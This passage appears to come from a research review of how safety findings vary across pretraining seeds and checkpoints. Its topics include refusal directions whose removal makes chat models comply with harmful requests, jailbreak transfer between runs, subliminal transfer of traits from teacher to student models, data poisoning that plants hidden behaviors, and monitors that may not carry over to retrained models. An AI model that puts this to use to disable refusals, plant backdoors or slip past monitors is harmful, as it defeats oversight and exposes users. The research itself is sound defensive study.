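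Two dictionaries trained on the same model usually differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that individual features are unstable across dictionary seeds but the subspaces they span together are reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its dictionaries from three seeds and counts features as matching only if their cosine similarity is above 0.7. A comparison of language-model seeds needs a baseline that measures how much dictionaries trained on the same model differ, or it will mistake differences between the dictionaries for differences between the models.

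The recovery in explained variance is also weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. McCann ran the same experiments on a tiny model that checks whether brackets match. There, a dictionary reconstructed random noise almost as well as real activations when the noise had the same mean and covariance, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. So a rotation that lines up the main directions of variation may be enough for a high score, even if the individual features don't agree.

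A better test is whether a feature switches on for the same tokens in both models. In Pythia 70M, the average correlation between a feature's activation strengths in two seeds was at most 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. After the rotation, 15 to 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. The rotation clearly finds some real similarity between the seeds, but most features still behave rather differently in another run.

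Checkpoints of a single run raise the same problem. When McCann applied a dictionary trained at step 3,000 to the final checkpoint, explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, and a rotation brought it back to 0.73. This was one pair of checkpoints at one layer. An alternative is the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, with a separate version of eᵢ and dᵢ for each. If a feature's dᵢ is long at one checkpoint and close to zero at another, the feature is specific to the first. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow linguistic features through pretraining. The same method could be used on several seeds, which would remove the need to match dictionaries afterward.

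### Reusing a monitor or a steering vector

A simple monitor computes a score w · x from an activation x and raises an alarm if the score is too high. If a developer retrains the model from a new seed, w points in an effectively random direction in the new model's space. The developer can use the rotation R to convert the monitor. For an activation y from the new model, yR is the nearest equivalent in the old model's space, so the converted monitor has weights Rw.

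*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) shows that a rotation can also align embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Retraining one normally makes its output incompatible with the stored lists, but the rotation made them compatible again. However, search depends on overall similarity between texts, while a safety monitor may depend on a single direction in which activations vary little. Fitting the rotation minimizes total squared error, so it mostly aligns directions in which activations vary a lot, and a direction that matters only for rare, dangerous requests hardly affects the fit.

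McCann's correlations suggest particular caution with monitors that watch a single dictionary feature. A monitor trained on labeled examples may do better, but McCann did not test one. A developer who still has the labeled examples can train a new monitor on the new model with little compute, so rotation is mainly useful when labels are scarce or no longer available. The basic rotation method also requires activations of the same width in both models, so it won't work if the next model has a different size.

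A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. McCann built three from one Pythia 70M seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the other seeds. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured it with KL divergence, which doesn't capture the direction of a change. The vectors may have only disrupted the other models, as a random vector might.

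McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before reusing it, but reports no steering results with the rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a suitable test, but applies it between different models rather than between seeds. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts and steers with vectors for other concepts. It then compares the effect with that of the receiving model's own vector, a random direction, and a rotation fitted to wrongly paired concepts. The study concludes that representations in language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation. Running the same test on PolyPythias would need no new pretraining.

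### Whether refusal has a precursor in the base model

The best-studied internal safety signal is the refusal direction. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model, average the activations for each group at a fixed position, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the component along a direction r from a chat model's activations makes it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and that adding r makes it refuse harmless requests. Ai2 publishes its base models and checkpoints from later stages of training, so researchers can look for this direction before the model has learned to refuse.

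*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compares the base version of OLMo 2 1B with four post-training checkpoints, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction r made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, OLMo refused nearly every prompt, and removing r reduced refusals. The direction changed little after that, though removing it had a larger effect at later checkpoints.

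Labunets attributes much of this to the training examples. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", which pushes the activations for many different requests in the same direction. Further fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings made it harder to disable refusal by removing a single direction.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied Olmo 3 7B. Removing r from the chat model cut its refusal rate from 25 percent to zero. To look for a precursor, however, the study only compared directions. It computed r in the base model, using the same two groups of requests as for the finished chat model, and measured the cosine between the two directions:

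| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated random directions | 0.012 |
| 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations | 0.070 |
| Base model's r and chat model's r | 0.155 |
| Directions for moral content, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |

A cosine of 0.155 means an angle of about 81 degrees, so the directions are nearly perpendicular but closer than chance would explain. The estimates of both directions were very reliable, so noise does not explain the low cosine. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the base model has a weak precursor and that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism from scratch. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, so the precursor was not gradually turning into the final direction. Those checkpoints can't show when the precursor first appeared.

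The paper often contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, the similarity that the moral directions reach by the end of pretraining. It is fairer to contrast 0.155 with 0.757, because both figures come from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and that gap is still large.

The two studies tested different things in the base model, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Labunets tested whether removing r reduces refusals, which could not have revealed a precursor because the base model hardly ever refuses. Reblitz-Richardson found a faint resemblance between directions but did not show that the base model's direction has any effect. Adding that direction to the base or chat model's activations and counting refusals would be more informative. The evidence so far suggests that models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests during pretraining and acquire most of the refusal response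 during fine-tuning.

Comparing one direction per model could also miss part of the mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) argues that refusal is more complex than one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applied its own safety training to Llama and Gemma models and identified several refusal directions during training. In each final model, four to six of these directions could still make the model refuse harmless requests when added individually. The training method was designed for safety research, so ordinary chat models may have fewer such directions.

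Reblitz-Richardson also found that the refusal direction in Olmo 3 7B is among the 10% of directions in which activations vary least. This is a problem for transferring a refusal monitor to a new run by rotation, because the fit gives little weight to such directions. The rotation could reproduce most of an activation accurately and still map the refusal direction incorrectly.

Both OLMo studies followed a single pretraining run, so they can't show whether the precursor or the final direction recurs across seeds. Refusal behavior differs between runs of one recipe, and the directions behind it may differ too. The 150 safety-trained models from Chang and colleagues would allow a direct test. Two post-trainings of the same base model start from identical weights, so researchers could compare their refusal directions without a rotation. For different pretraining runs, they would have to fit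 a rotation on ordinary text, then check whether the rotated direction still controls refusal in the other model.

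## Safety experiments built on released suites

Chang and colleagues trained their 150 models for what is probably the most thorough safety experiment on a released suite so far. They measured how much the jailbreaks found in a model depend on its pretraining run. Testers usually look for jailbreaks in a single checkpoint, and can easily attribute whatever they find to the model's data and safety training.

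### Which jailbreaks work on which model

The models cover 25 recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe and two post-training runs per pretraining run. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks, 20 times each. The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. If two models fail on the same prompts, their rates will be highly correlated.

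Twenty answers measure a rate only roughly. For a model that refuses a prompt half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ ρᵦ)

Here r is the measured correlation between two models, and ρₐ and ρᵦ are their reliabilities. A model's reliability is the expected correlation between two separate sets of 20 answers from it. To estimate it, the team correlated the rates from the model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. If that correlation is h, the reliability is 2h/(1 + h), which corrects for each half having only ten answers. For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, each reliability is 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.93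 becomes 0.98.

| | Same run, new post-training seed | New run of the same recipe | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that breaks one model at least 90% of the time does the same to the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| How often one model's most effective tenth of prompts break the other, relative to the first | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |

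Changing the pretraining run makes far more difference than changing the post-training seed, and also changing the recipe adds little further difference. The correlations followed this order for all 25 recipes.

Suppose each model's rates are the sum of four independent parts: one common to all models, and one each from the recipe, the run and the post-training seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. On that assumption, about 78 percent of the variation between prompts is common to all 150 models, 3 percent comes from the recipe, 17 percent from the run and 2 percent from the post-training seed.

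Earlier red-teaming is still partly useful for a new run, because some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none. But which attack template works with which harmful request seems to depend heavily on the run. In one benchmark, each of 1,212 prompts combines one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. When Chang and colleagues subtracted estimates of how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, the gap between the same-run and different-run correlations grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

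### Ranking attacks and ranking recipes

A red team may also want to know which attack is the most dangerous. The most effective of the 91 templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67 percent of pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27 percent when the pretraining seed changed. These figures exaggerate the instability, because each template was measured on only 5 to 24 prompts and several may be nearly tied for first place.

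Comparing two templates at a time avoids most of this problem. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2 percent of the time when the same run was post-trained again with a new seed, and 25.3 percent of the time on another pretraining run of the same recipe. For leads of more than 20 points, the rates were 0.05 percent and 8.9 percent. A developer who fixes the worst few attacks found on one run and then pretrains again could easily have fixed the wrong ones.

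The recipe affects how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. It accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the average non-refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. The interval for the recipe's share is very wide, at 12 to 70 percent. Even so, the correlations do not show that the choice of training data hardly affects safety.

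A model's failures are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of 75 runs twice, then used the failure rates from one post-training to match every model from the other to the right run. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98 percent of the time. The same method identified the recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. They did not test whether a run's failure pattern persists after a different kind of fine-tuning.

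### Checks on the jailbreak result

The judge, WildGuard, was the weakest part of the measurement. Its labels implied that models failed to refuse 52.8 percent of the time, but the team revised the figure to 27.8 percent after an audit. Two post-trainings of the same run give very similar answers, so WildGuard could make the same mistakes on both and inflate the correlation between them.

To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. With these labels, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.036 to 0.294. With WildGuard's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203. The effect also appeared with a second automatic judge. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain from the human labels.

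For one recipe, the team also replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with examples from other public datasets. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old ones. For that recipe, the gap was 0.204 at 150M, 0.211 at 300M and 0.171 at 1B. Three runs at each size are too few to tell whether the gap shrinks as models grow, which would matter a lot to anyone applying the result to a frontier model.

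All the base models came from DataDecide, and all the post-training followed one general method. The two post-training seeds differed only in the order of the examples. Labs change much more than that when they update a model, so the 0.984 correlation is probably close to the best case for how well red-teaming results carry over to an updated model.

### Subliminal learning between different runs

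Subliminal learning could affect many models, because developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In 2026 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a teacher with a preference for a certain animal passed that preference to its student through lists of numbers, even after the researchers filtered out any reference to the animal. They reported similar results for misaligned behavior.

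Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models with independent initializations. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect it when models share an initialization. Under certain conditions, training such a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This suggested that building the teacher and student on different base models would be a simple precaution.

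But two copies of a base model have more in common than their initialization. They also have the same data order, corpus, size and architecture. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used PolyPythias and DataDecide to separate these factors, since the suites contain pairs of models with some of them in common but not others. (The researchers had to retrain two of the models because EleutherAI's release had mislabeled ones.) The main experiment worked as follows:

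1. Fine-tune a base model on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that isn't a clean list.
3. Fine-tune a fresh base model on 10,000 of the lists. This is the student.
4. Measure the probability the student gives to the animal after 50 new openings, and subtract the probability from a control student that trained on lists from an untuned model.

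The team repeated this thousands of times with different training settings. They counted a student as a success if it assigned the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median increase among successes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia 160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
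| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **DataDecide 1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Different kinds of model** | | |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M and DataDecide 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

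In every group, far more students succeeded than chance would explain, so subliminal learning does not require a shared initialization. But transfer is much weaker between different runs. The medians understate this difference because they exclude the students that failed, and 81 percent of students failed among Pythia pairs that differ in both initialization and data order.

The largest increase in that group was 61.1 points, so rare pairs of runs and settings can produce a strong effect. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer would probably notice this decline and stop training earlier.

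Sharing an initialization helped only in the Pythia models. In the DataDecide models, pairs with the same initialization and different corpora did no better than pairs that differed in both. Chang and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect of initialization alone on which jailbreaks work at 1B parameters. The Pythia and DataDecide models differ in size, architecture and training data, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

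### When the student learns from probabilities

The same study tested training in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These probabilities contain much more information than a list of numbers. With this method, preferences passed between different runs about as well as between copies of the same model. They also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, which included Pythia models up to 6.9B and two generations of Qwen.

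Transfer between different models seems to weaken the precaution of using different base models, but much of it may be ordinary learning from probabilities that the text filter doesn't cover. The student's text contains no animals, yet the teacher still assigns a probability to each animal's name as a possible next word. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none remained in a similar test from Pythia 160M to 410M.

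### Which checkpoints can teach and which can learn

Researchers used saved checkpoints to see when the ability to transfer a preference develops. Transfer through number lists between copies of the same Pythia 160M checkpoint was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. The timing and size of the rise varied between runs. Teachers from the early checkpoints had learned the animal preference almost perfectly, so a weak preference in the teacher does not explain the weak transfer.

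To separate the teacher's role from the student's, the researchers took 13 checkpoints of a run between steps 75,000 and 143,000 and tried every combination of teacher and student. This gives a grid of 169 results. A simple formula describes it well:

transfer from checkpoint i to checkpoint j ≈ tᵢ × sⱼ

where tᵢ is how well checkpoint i transmits a preference and sⱼ is how readily checkpoint j acquires one. With a small correction for how close together the checkpoints are, this explained 90 to 97 percent of the variation in results held out from the fit, across 13 such grids. Because the factors multiply, transfer is weak if either one is small.

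In one run, the checkpoint at step 85,000 was a poor student but a fairly good teacher. When the students learned from probabilities instead of number lists, checkpoints became able to transmit a preference between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and to acquire one between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Teachers from late checkpoints had a stronger preference, yet passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000.

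A developer who tests one checkpoint as both teacher and student and finds no transfer can't conclude that the checkpoint is safe in either role. It might still pass a trait to a later checkpoint. Such transfer would be hard to discover from final models alone.

### Competing explanations

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the teacher and student must share an initialization. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They infer that the signal depends on meaningless quirks in the weights, and that a student can decode it only if it has the same quirks, which would normally require the same starting point.

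Hadley and Gultepe did not test models with different initializations, so their conclusion that "shared initialization is required" is an inference, and results from PolyPythias and DataDecide contradict it. Both studies fit a weaker claim, that some of the signal comes from quirks of one model and some from associations that many models learn. The noise may also have made the models easier to change through fine-tuning in general. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the noise test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove noise is the cause in ordinary models.

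The number lists may also contain a simpler signal than a hidden quirk. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* replaced the teacher's lists with new ones that kept only how often each number came first, and drew every number independently to remove any pattern in their order. Between copies of the same model, these lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in the DataDecide models. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so the signal may differ between kinds of model.

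Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, transfer was strongest at certain sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when they tested the student with a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). But the Pythia study found transfer when training all the weights of a 160M model, so LoRA can't be necessary in every case.

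*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original result for animals in Qwen and found that it extends to politicians. The share of Qwen's answers naming Donald Trump as its favorite politician rose from about 0.06 percent to 78 percent. The effects were smaller in Gemma, and Ministral 8B showed almost none.

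Based on the last result, van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable if researchers can find out what makes Ministral different. The difference might come from Mistral's recipe or be specific to that one run, and there is no good way to tell without a second Ministral run. PolyPythias runs of the same recipe already differ in how strongly they transfer preferences.

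### Branching off from a released checkpoint

Researchers can resume training from a saved checkpoint under different conditions. The resulting models share the same history up to that checkpoint, which makes it easier to identify what caused any later differences between them.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint about 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They made six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. One branch used ordinary web text, and another used safety text, in which a critique follows each unsafe draft answer. They then gave all six the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and then the same preference training for general helpfulness.

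After the fine-tuning, the web and safety branches had nearly the same refusal rates and general ability. Lu and colleagues then measured how much refusal each branch lost in the next stage:

erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

The web branch lost 32.2 points and the safety branch lost 24.0. With reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead, the web branch lost 16.9 points and the safety branch lost 6.1, although both learned the task equally well. A test of refusals right after fine-tuning would not have shown the difference.

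When two branches received the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, the branch that received the safety text last had a smaller drop in refusal rate on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the drop was 34.8 points, compared with 50.7 in the other branch. The main result also appeared when training branched from a Pythia 1B checkpoint, though those branches started with different refusal rates.

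Extra pretraining on safety text probably wouldn't help a fully trained model. The advantage of the safety text fell from 9.1 points when the branch started at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it may be zero. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. The three seeds varied only the later stages, so the error bars don't include chance differences from the 500 million tokens of extra pretraining.

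In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used released checkpoints to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior. For their main experiment, they trained 72 models themselves instead of using a public suite. The models ranged from 600M to 13B parameters, with three seeds for each configuration. An attack needed roughly the same number of planted documents at every size, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text.

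For follow-up tests, Souly and colleagues resumed training of Pythia 6.9B instead of pretraining more models. EleutherAI had published the optimizer states as well as the weights, so they could closely reproduce the original training process. They inserted the same amount of text designed to teach the model a hidden behavior at three points, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining to almost the end. The amount of clean text the model had already read made no clear difference to how well it learned the behavior. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

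These results agree with the experiments from scratch, which is some evidence that resuming a run is a reasonable substitute for repeating it. But the team chose behaviors that are easy to measure in a base model, such as switching languages. Their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training in the models they tested. These results don't show whether a more harmful behavior would survive in a larger model.

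### Which experiments needed a public suite

The four studies depended on different parts of the releases:

| Study | Starting point | Used repeat pretraining seeds | Used intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | DataDecide | Yes | Only to compare reruns with the released runs |
| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | PolyPythias, DataDecide | Yes | Yes |
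| Lu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, Pythia 1B | No | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, follow-up tests | Pythia 6.9B | No | Yes, with optimizer records |

The full jailbreak study would have been very hard to do without DataDecide. Pretraining one 1B model took about 745 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, while post-training a model took about 30. Pretraining all 75 base models would have taken about 56,000 chip-hours, roughly five times what the entire project used. Chang and colleagues trained four 1B models themselves for their reruns, which would have been enough for a smaller study comparing a few runs of one recipe. They needed the full suite to show that the result holds across 25 recipes and to compare the effect of the run with that of the recipe.

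The suites gave the subliminal learning team ready-made runs with many checkpoints. The team could probably have trained its own 160M models, since it did retrain a few, and doing so would have avoided the mislabeled ones in the suites. Training the 1B models for its comparisons across corpora would have required much more compute.

Lu and colleagues could have trained a model on 49 billion tokens in perhaps 365 H200-hours, based on the figure for DataDecide's 100-billion-token runs. Reaching 4 trillion tokens would have taken around 30,000 H200-hours. So they could have found the effect without a public checkpoint, but would have had trouble discovering that it fades. One run with many checkpoints was enough for this study and for the resumed poisoning tests.

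Before these releases, researchers often chose topics they could study without pretraining a model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) attributes the earlier focus on poisoning in post-training to the high cost of pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces that cost another way, by putting several experiments into a single pretraining run. These include two kinds of poisoning that earlier researchers had tested in separate models. The method works for treatments that affect only certain text, but it can't show how results vary between runs and is unsuitable for testing a change that affects the whole model, such as a new initialization.

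Emergent misalignment is one safety topic where more runs would help. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* found it in all four of its main 6.9B models after fine-tuning on each of three such datasets, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. The rates varied between models, but with one run per mixture, it's unclear whether the data or chance caused the differences.

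*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied the same problem with small models in an artificial world. The misalignment generalized more when the pretraining data contained more examples of the bad behavior on a harder task, but this made no difference on an easy one. The paper calls repeating the experiment with real language "computationally prohibitive" at the scale needed for meaningful statistics.

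Researchers could answer part of this question with much less compute by fine-tuning the 150 safety-trained DataDecide models on the same bad examples and measuring how much the results vary between recipes and between runs. But the 25 corpora differ in many ways, and their makers did not control how much misaligned behavior each one describes. To measure the effect of those descriptions, a developer would have to pretrain new models on corpora that differ only in how much of this text they contain, with several seeds for each corpus.

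## Errors in released suites, and what an exact rerun reproduces

Researchers who compare released runs usually trust the developer's description of how the runs differ. In October 2026 one team checked six of the PolyPythias runs and found errors in the descriptions of both kinds of run. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the audit in an appendix. The team includes a researcher at EleutherAI, which released the suite.

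### The mislabeled 160M runs

The six runs are the extra 160M runs in the collection from van der Wal and colleagues. Three are "weight-seed" runs, meant to change only the initialization, and three are "data-seed" runs, meant to change only the data order. The audit team also expected each data-seed run to have the same data order as the main-suite run with the same seed number.

The team first compared the weights at step 0 and step 1. A Pythia-160M model has 148 blocks of weights, and 98 of them start at fixed values in every run, so only the other 50 can show which seed a run used. The distance between two runs with weights A and B is

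d = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

Two independent random sets of weights of the same overall size are nearly perpendicular, so ‖A − B‖² is about 2‖A‖² and d is about √2, or 1.41. The weight-seed runs were this far from Pythia-160M at step 0, as expected. At step 1 the distance was zero, because something had overwritten the new random weights with an exact copy of the original ones.

To check whether the step 1 files were a bad upload and the real training had continued from the step 0 weights, the team looked at the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every token. Pythia-160M's table has 50,304 rows for 50,277 tokens, which leaves 27 padding rows that no text uses. Training therefore changes these rows only through weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, so the rows get shorter but keep their direction. In all three runs, the cosine between each padding row at step 1 and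 the same row at the end of training was above 0.999999997, which shows that the runs had trained from the copied weights.

The embedding table also contains evidence of data order. Most tokens appear in the very first batch, but some rare ones don't, and a token's row stays the same until the token turns up. (Weight decay changes it too, but at first by too little to register in the 16-bit numbers of the saved files.) The set of unchanged rows at each early checkpoint is therefore a fingerprint of what the run has read so far. For two runs with unchanged sets U and V, the team computed the overlap

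J = |U ∩ V| / |U ∪ V|

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. They tested the method on the actual packed data for Pythia-160M, and it was accurate with one exception, where an update was too small to show up in the saved file.

The weight-seed runs had the same data order as the original. The data-seed runs had different orders, as described in the collection, but these did not match those of main-suite seeds 1, 2 and 3, or of any other main-suite run the team compared.

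### A leftover gradient

The three weight-seed runs diverged from Pythia-160M almost immediately in training, although they had looked like exact repeats of it. Their change in weights from step 1 to step 2 had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the same change in Pythia-160M. Preferences also passed between the runs much less readily than between copies of one model.

The cause was in the optimizer, Adam, which updates its running average m of the gradients g at every step by

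m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

and moves the weights according to m, scaled by a similar average of squared gradients. Pythia's learning rate is zero at the first step, so that step leaves the weights unchanged but still stores a gradient in m. The team suspected that each weight-seed run had computed its first gradient from its own random weights, and that the overwriting had then replaced the weights but not m. The next update would then include a gradient from a model that no longer existed. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, that gradient counts almost as much as the new one.

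They tested this on one small block of weights whose gradient can be calculated exactly. The update they predicted from the step 0 weights had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the real one in all three runs. The audit does not identify what overwrote the weights.

By step 143,000, the weight-seed runs were about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed runs were. This is probably why the error was hard to notice. Anyone who compared only the finished models would have found about as much variation as they expected from a new initialization.

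### Which findings the errors affect

Researchers can't use the weight-seed runs to measure the effect of a new initialization, or treat them as independent repeats. A study that used them to measure that effect instead measured how much a run changes after a small disturbance at the start.

In a July 2026 copy of the collection, each of the six runs had between 50,700 and 64,500 downloads, while no ordinary 160M seed had more than 2,600. Automated scripts can inflate these counts, but the runs were probably widely used.

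The data-seed runs can still be compared with the original Pythia-160M to isolate the effect of data order, because they start from the same weights and train on the data in a different order. But data-seed 1 can't be paired with main-suite seed 1 to get two runs with the same order and different initializations. The runs are also unsuitable for studying memorization until someone works out their actual data orders.

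Findings from the main suite are mostly unaffected. The team confirmed that seeds 1, 2 and 3 at 160M have the correct initializations, but did not report the same check for the other 42 runs that PolyPythias added. Someone should check those too, since it takes only the step 0 and step 1 files. The fingerprint method could also test whether each run trained on the shuffled text published for its seed. Memorization studies that use the published text depend on that match.

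### Repeating a run from its own seed

For their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues deliberately tested how well a run can be repeated, which the weight-seed runs had tested by accident. They pretrained one of the 1B DataDecide models twice more, with the same seed, code and data, to see whether the models would fail on the same jailbreak prompts.

Ai2 had not published the settings for its runs, so the researchers reconstructed them from the training scripts. The starting weights matched the released ones exactly, but the data order was harder to check. A model predicts text better if it has just trained on it, so they measured each released 150M run's loss on the 50 batches it should have seen most recently. The loss was about 0.30 lower with the order reconstructed for that run's seed than with any other order. They could not match the GPU type or the exact version of every software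 library.

| | Same run, post-trained twice | New run, same seed | New run, different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of failures on jailbreak prompts | 0.985 | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Correlation of refusals on harmless prompts | 0.988 | 0.819 | 0.851 |
| Distance between base models' weights | 0 | 1.32 to 1.34 | 1.42 |

The correlations were measured after post-training and corrected for sampling noise. On jailbreaks, repeating the seed closed only about 18 percent of the gap between a different-seed run and an exact reproduction of the original. On harmless prompts, same-seed models agreed slightly less than different-seed models. The final weights of the first rerun had a cosine similarity of 0.110 with those of the original, compared with 0.0004 for two different seeds, so a little of the shared starting point remains after training.

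There were only three same-seed pairs of base models, but all three had higher jailbreak correlations (0.839 to 0.851) than any of the three different-seed pairs (0.793 to 0.833). The difference between same-seed and different-seed pairs is therefore probably real, though too small to be useful to a red team.

The reruns did reproduce the average results. The three released runs had a mean loss of 2.655 on held-out text, and the reruns had 2.649 and 2.652. On ten standard benchmarks, the released runs averaged 57.9 percent, and the reruns scored 58.1 and 57.8. The reruns were therefore adequate for claims about the recipe's average performance. But a developer could not tell from these averages that the reruns had failed to recreate the model in which somebody found a particular jailbreak.

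### Hardware, initialization and data order

These differences appeared even between the two reruns, which used the same machines and software but had a correlation of only 0.851. The first rerun and Ai2's original, trained on different hardware and software, had a correlation of 0.839. The gap of 0.011 has a 95 percent interval from −0.001 to 0.023, so changing the hardware and software may have made no difference. Without repeatable arithmetic, Ai2 itself probably couldn't have recreated its model by running the job again.

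Chang and colleagues also trained two partial reruns, to separate initialization from data order. One combined the initialization of released run 1 with the data order of run 2, and the other did the reverse. With the two released runs, this gave pairs that shared only one factor and pairs that shared neither:

| What the two runs share | Correlation on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|
| Initialization only | 0.822 |
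| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

The null result is less precise than it looks. The intervals for the differences extend less than 0.01 either side of zero, but they cover only the choice of prompts. When the researchers left out one base model at a time, the standard errors for the comparisons with pairs that share neither factor were 0.04 to 0.05. These are larger than the 0.030 advantage from sharing the full seed, so an effect of that size from either factor could easily have gone undetected. The pairs that share one factor also compare a run by Ai2 with a run by Chang and colleagues, unlike the pairs that share neither.

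For roughly the first hundred steps, a rerun can probably supply checkpoints that the developer never saved, because same-seed 1B runs are still only about 2 percent apart by then. By step 2,500, the distance between the first rerun and the original was already 86 percent of the distance between different seeds. A rerun of one of the MultiBERTs, for example, could show what typically happens before step 20,000, but not what happened in the original run.

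### Post-training is much easier to repeat

Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models again from the same base weights and with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the work between processors. The corrected correlation between each new model and its earlier version averaged 0.9999. The weights still differed, by about a quarter as much as when the post-training seed changed.

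Post-training is probably so reproducible because it is short, uses a low learning rate and starts from a model that has already learned most of what it will learn. If a developer publishes a base model, the post-training data and the exact code, others can reproduce the finished model very closely without its weights.

Even so, settings that seem purely technical can affect training. When the team tried different ways of dividing the work, one gave a higher training loss on 44 of the first 48 steps, and they did not use it for that stage.

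### One setting, two learning-rate schedules

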